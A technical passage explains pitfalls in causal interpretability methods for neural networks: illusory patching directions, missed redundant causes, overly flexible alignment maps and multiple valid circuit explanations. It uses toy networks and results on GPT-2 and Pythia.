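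For the three-unit network, the hypothesis "$c$ reads $a$ and not $b$" allows scrubbing to replace $b$ with any value, but $a$ only with its value on an input with the same $x$. These replacements leave $c$ unchanged, so the hypothesis passes. "$c$ reads $b$ and not $a$" fits the recordings equally well, but it allows random values for $a$ and fails. "$c$ reads both" also passes, because it allows no replacement that could change $c$. A pass therefore shows that the parts a hypothesis leaves out are dispensable, but not that the parts it includes are needed. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* tests six published circuits, and one of its tests checks whether a circuit contains more than it needs.

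### Directions that work for the wrong reason

All these tests can be passed in unintended ways. The best-known dispute is over swaps along a learned direction. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that such a swap can change the output exactly as predicted without affecting the pathway the network normally uses.

Their example extends the three-unit case with a unit $d$ that is always off but has a strong connection to $c$:

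$$a = x, \qquad b = x, \qquad d = 0, \qquad c = a + 2d$$

Normally only $a$ affects $c$. We now swap along the direction halfway between $b$ and $d$, from a source with $x = 5$ into a base with $x = 1$.

1. The base activities $(b, d, a)$ are $(1, 0, 1)$ and the source's are $(5, 0, 5)$.
2. With $\mathbf{v} = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, their components along $\mathbf{v}$ differ by $4/\sqrt{2}$.
3. Adding that much of $\mathbf{v}$ to the base gives $(3, 2, 1)$.
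4. The output is $1 + 2\times 2 = 5$, exactly what the source would have produced.

The direction gets its information from $b$, which knows $x$ but affects nothing, and its effect from $d$, which affects $c$ but knows nothing. Setting $b$ alone to 5 would have left the output at 1. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion and describe such directions as

$$\mathbf{v}_{\text{illusory}} = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\big(\mathbf{v}_{\text{disconnected}} + \mathbf{v}_{\text{dormant}}\big)$$

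Makelov, Lange and Nanda expect illusions from activation patching to be common in the feedforward layers of transformers. A layer's hidden neurons outnumber the dimensions it writes to, so many directions among those neurons have no effect on the layer's output. On the indirect object task, they found a direction in one such layer of GPT-2 that seemed to encode which name came first, although earlier work had concluded that the layer contributes almost nothing. They also found a direction for the same information in the residual stream, and further experiments supported that one.

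To detect illusory directions, Makelov and colleagues split $\mathbf{v}$ into a part that affects the output of the next weights and a part that doesn't, then repeat the swap with only the first part. If the effect shrinks a lot, they suspect that the direction is illusory.

Wu and colleagues reply that this check also rejects good directions. In the example, the honest direction is $(0, 0, 1)$, which is unit $a$. Its readable part is $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, and swapping along that vector raises the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5. But this shortfall depends on leaving the readable part at its reduced length. According to Wu and colleagues, the original implementation rescales it to length 1, which they expected to make the shortfall larger. In this network, rescaling raises the output to 5 for both the honest and the illusory direction, because with a single output the readable part of every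 direction points the same way. The example is therefore too simple to show whether the check works.

Wu and colleagues' objections to the experiments are stronger. After swaps in the feedforward layers, GPT-2's answers matched the predictions in at most 4.2% of cases, compared with about 70% for the residual stream. They conclude that those layers contained nothing to find. Makelov and colleagues had instead measured how much a swap reduced the gap between the two names' scores. This reduction reached 46.7% in a case where only 4.2% of answers matched. A swap that lowers the right name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would halve the gap without changing any answer. In a second experiment, on recalling facts, each direction was learned from a single pair of facts, so it probably wouldn't work for others.

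Influence between units, however, needs a graded measure, because most single influences are too small to change an answer. Wu and colleagues don't dispute the algebra, but they reject the word "illusion" because they think these directions reflect real facts about the network's geometry. Either direction in the example can be used to control the output, but using $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ to find which units drive $c$ on ordinary inputs would give the wrong answer. Changing $b$ and $d$ separately would avoid this error.

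### Causes that counterfactual tests miss

An illusory direction is a false positive, but Mueller is more worried about false negatives. Ablation is a counterfactual test of whether the effect would have occurred without the cause, so it can miss the redundant and backup units described earlier.

Two units can also substitute for each other without being similar in general. Mueller imagines one unit that detects geographical terms, another that detects political terms, and a target that predicts the names of countries. On a narrow set of questions, both units are active and either is enough to activate the target, so ablating one changes little. On more varied text, one can be active without the other. An experimenter should therefore measure influence, like similarity, on diverse inputs. Mueller also recommends raising the activations of inactive units as well as ablating active ones.

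Mueller argues that the causes a search misses may not be random, because networks may encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others. The search would then consistently miss those kinds, which makes the misses harder to accept in exchange for a manageable search. Influence in a network is a matter of degree, so a partly redundant unit would still show a small effect. But researchers usually keep only effects above some threshold, so they treat small effects as absent.

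It is uncertain how often this happens in practice. Mueller notes that backup units are well documented but that, as of 2024, nobody had shown a group of simultaneously active, individually sufficient causes in a large language model. Mueller also doesn't recommend giving up counterfactual tests. One alternative, which defines a cause as whatever its effect regularly follows, would count $b$ as a cause of $c$ in the three-unit network.

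### Alignment maps that fit any network

Distributed alignment search looks for variables in linear directions, but the theory of causal abstraction doesn't require them to be linear. An *alignment map* is the function that translates activations into the algorithm's variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if this map can be arbitrarily complex, it can match any algorithm for a task to any network that solves the task. The main assumptions are that each layer preserves all the information about the input and that, for every possible output, each layer has some state that produces it.

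A swap usually creates a combination that no real input produces. A flexible map can translate that combination into any hidden state, including one that happens to give the right answer. The map is then performing the computation that the hypothesis attributes to the network.

In experiments, flexible maps succeeded even with networks that could not do the task:

- For the equality task, an untrained network with random weights reached over 80% accuracy after swaps.
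- For the indirect object task, an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect accuracy with Pythia-410M at every stage of training, although the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps.
- Smaller Pythia models that never learned the task could also be aligned with the algorithm. The match was perfect before training and somewhat worse after it.

An untrained network is therefore a useful control. If a method finds the same structure there, the structure comes from the method. Linear maps did better on this control, since their accuracy rose roughly as the model's performance did. But they sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task, which suggests that even a linear map can learn part of the answer. Testing on different material also helps. When Sutter and colleagues fitted the flexible map on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low.

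Restricting the search to linear maps looks reasonable for now. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), nobody has found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained language model, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences have clearly non-linear ones. But researchers who search only for linear variables are unlikely to find non-linear ones. Sutter and colleagues lean towards the linear view of their results but admit that they can't justify this preference formally.

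Measuring the influence of one neuron on another avoids this difficulty, because the experimenter changes one activation and reads the other without having to learn a map. The difficulty returns for any unit found by optimising for its effect, such as a direction from distributed alignment search.

### Several explanations for one network

Even without flexible maps, different hypotheses can pass the same test. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough to check every possibility. Their first example has two hidden layers of three units each and computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

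They first searched for circuits, meaning parts of the network that still compute XOR perfectly when everything else is removed, and found 85. They then tried to describe each unit in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, whose values fit the unit's activity. On average, about 536 descriptions fitted each circuit, for a total of 45,543. They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching for units that matched the algorithms' variables under interchange interventions. They found 159 perfect matches, with some for each algorithm.

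Larger networks made the problem worse. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of valid descriptions rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches from 8 to 3,700. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the numbers, but only up to about four gates. The final layers of a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones contained 3,209 valid circuits.

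Many of these explanations probably overlap, and preferring the smallest would remove some. But Méloux and colleagues found that preferring simpler explanations still left more than one, and they doubt that one extra unit is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation. They concede that networks this small may not be representative, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models has to show why.

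Whether it matters that two explanations predict equally well depends on the purpose. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different quantities but make the same predictions. Similarly, an explanation that predicts what a network will do after an intervention is useful even if another predicts it equally well. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* recommends that researchers establish whether their evidence rules out the alternatives before they claim more than predictive accuracy.

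The influence of one unit on another is not ambiguous in this way, because it is a single number once the experimenter has fixed the source, its new value, the inputs and the target. All 45,543 descriptions of the XOR network must be consistent with any such number measured in it. The number can still have more than one explanation. For example, the different mechanisms described earlier could all make similar units suppress each other.
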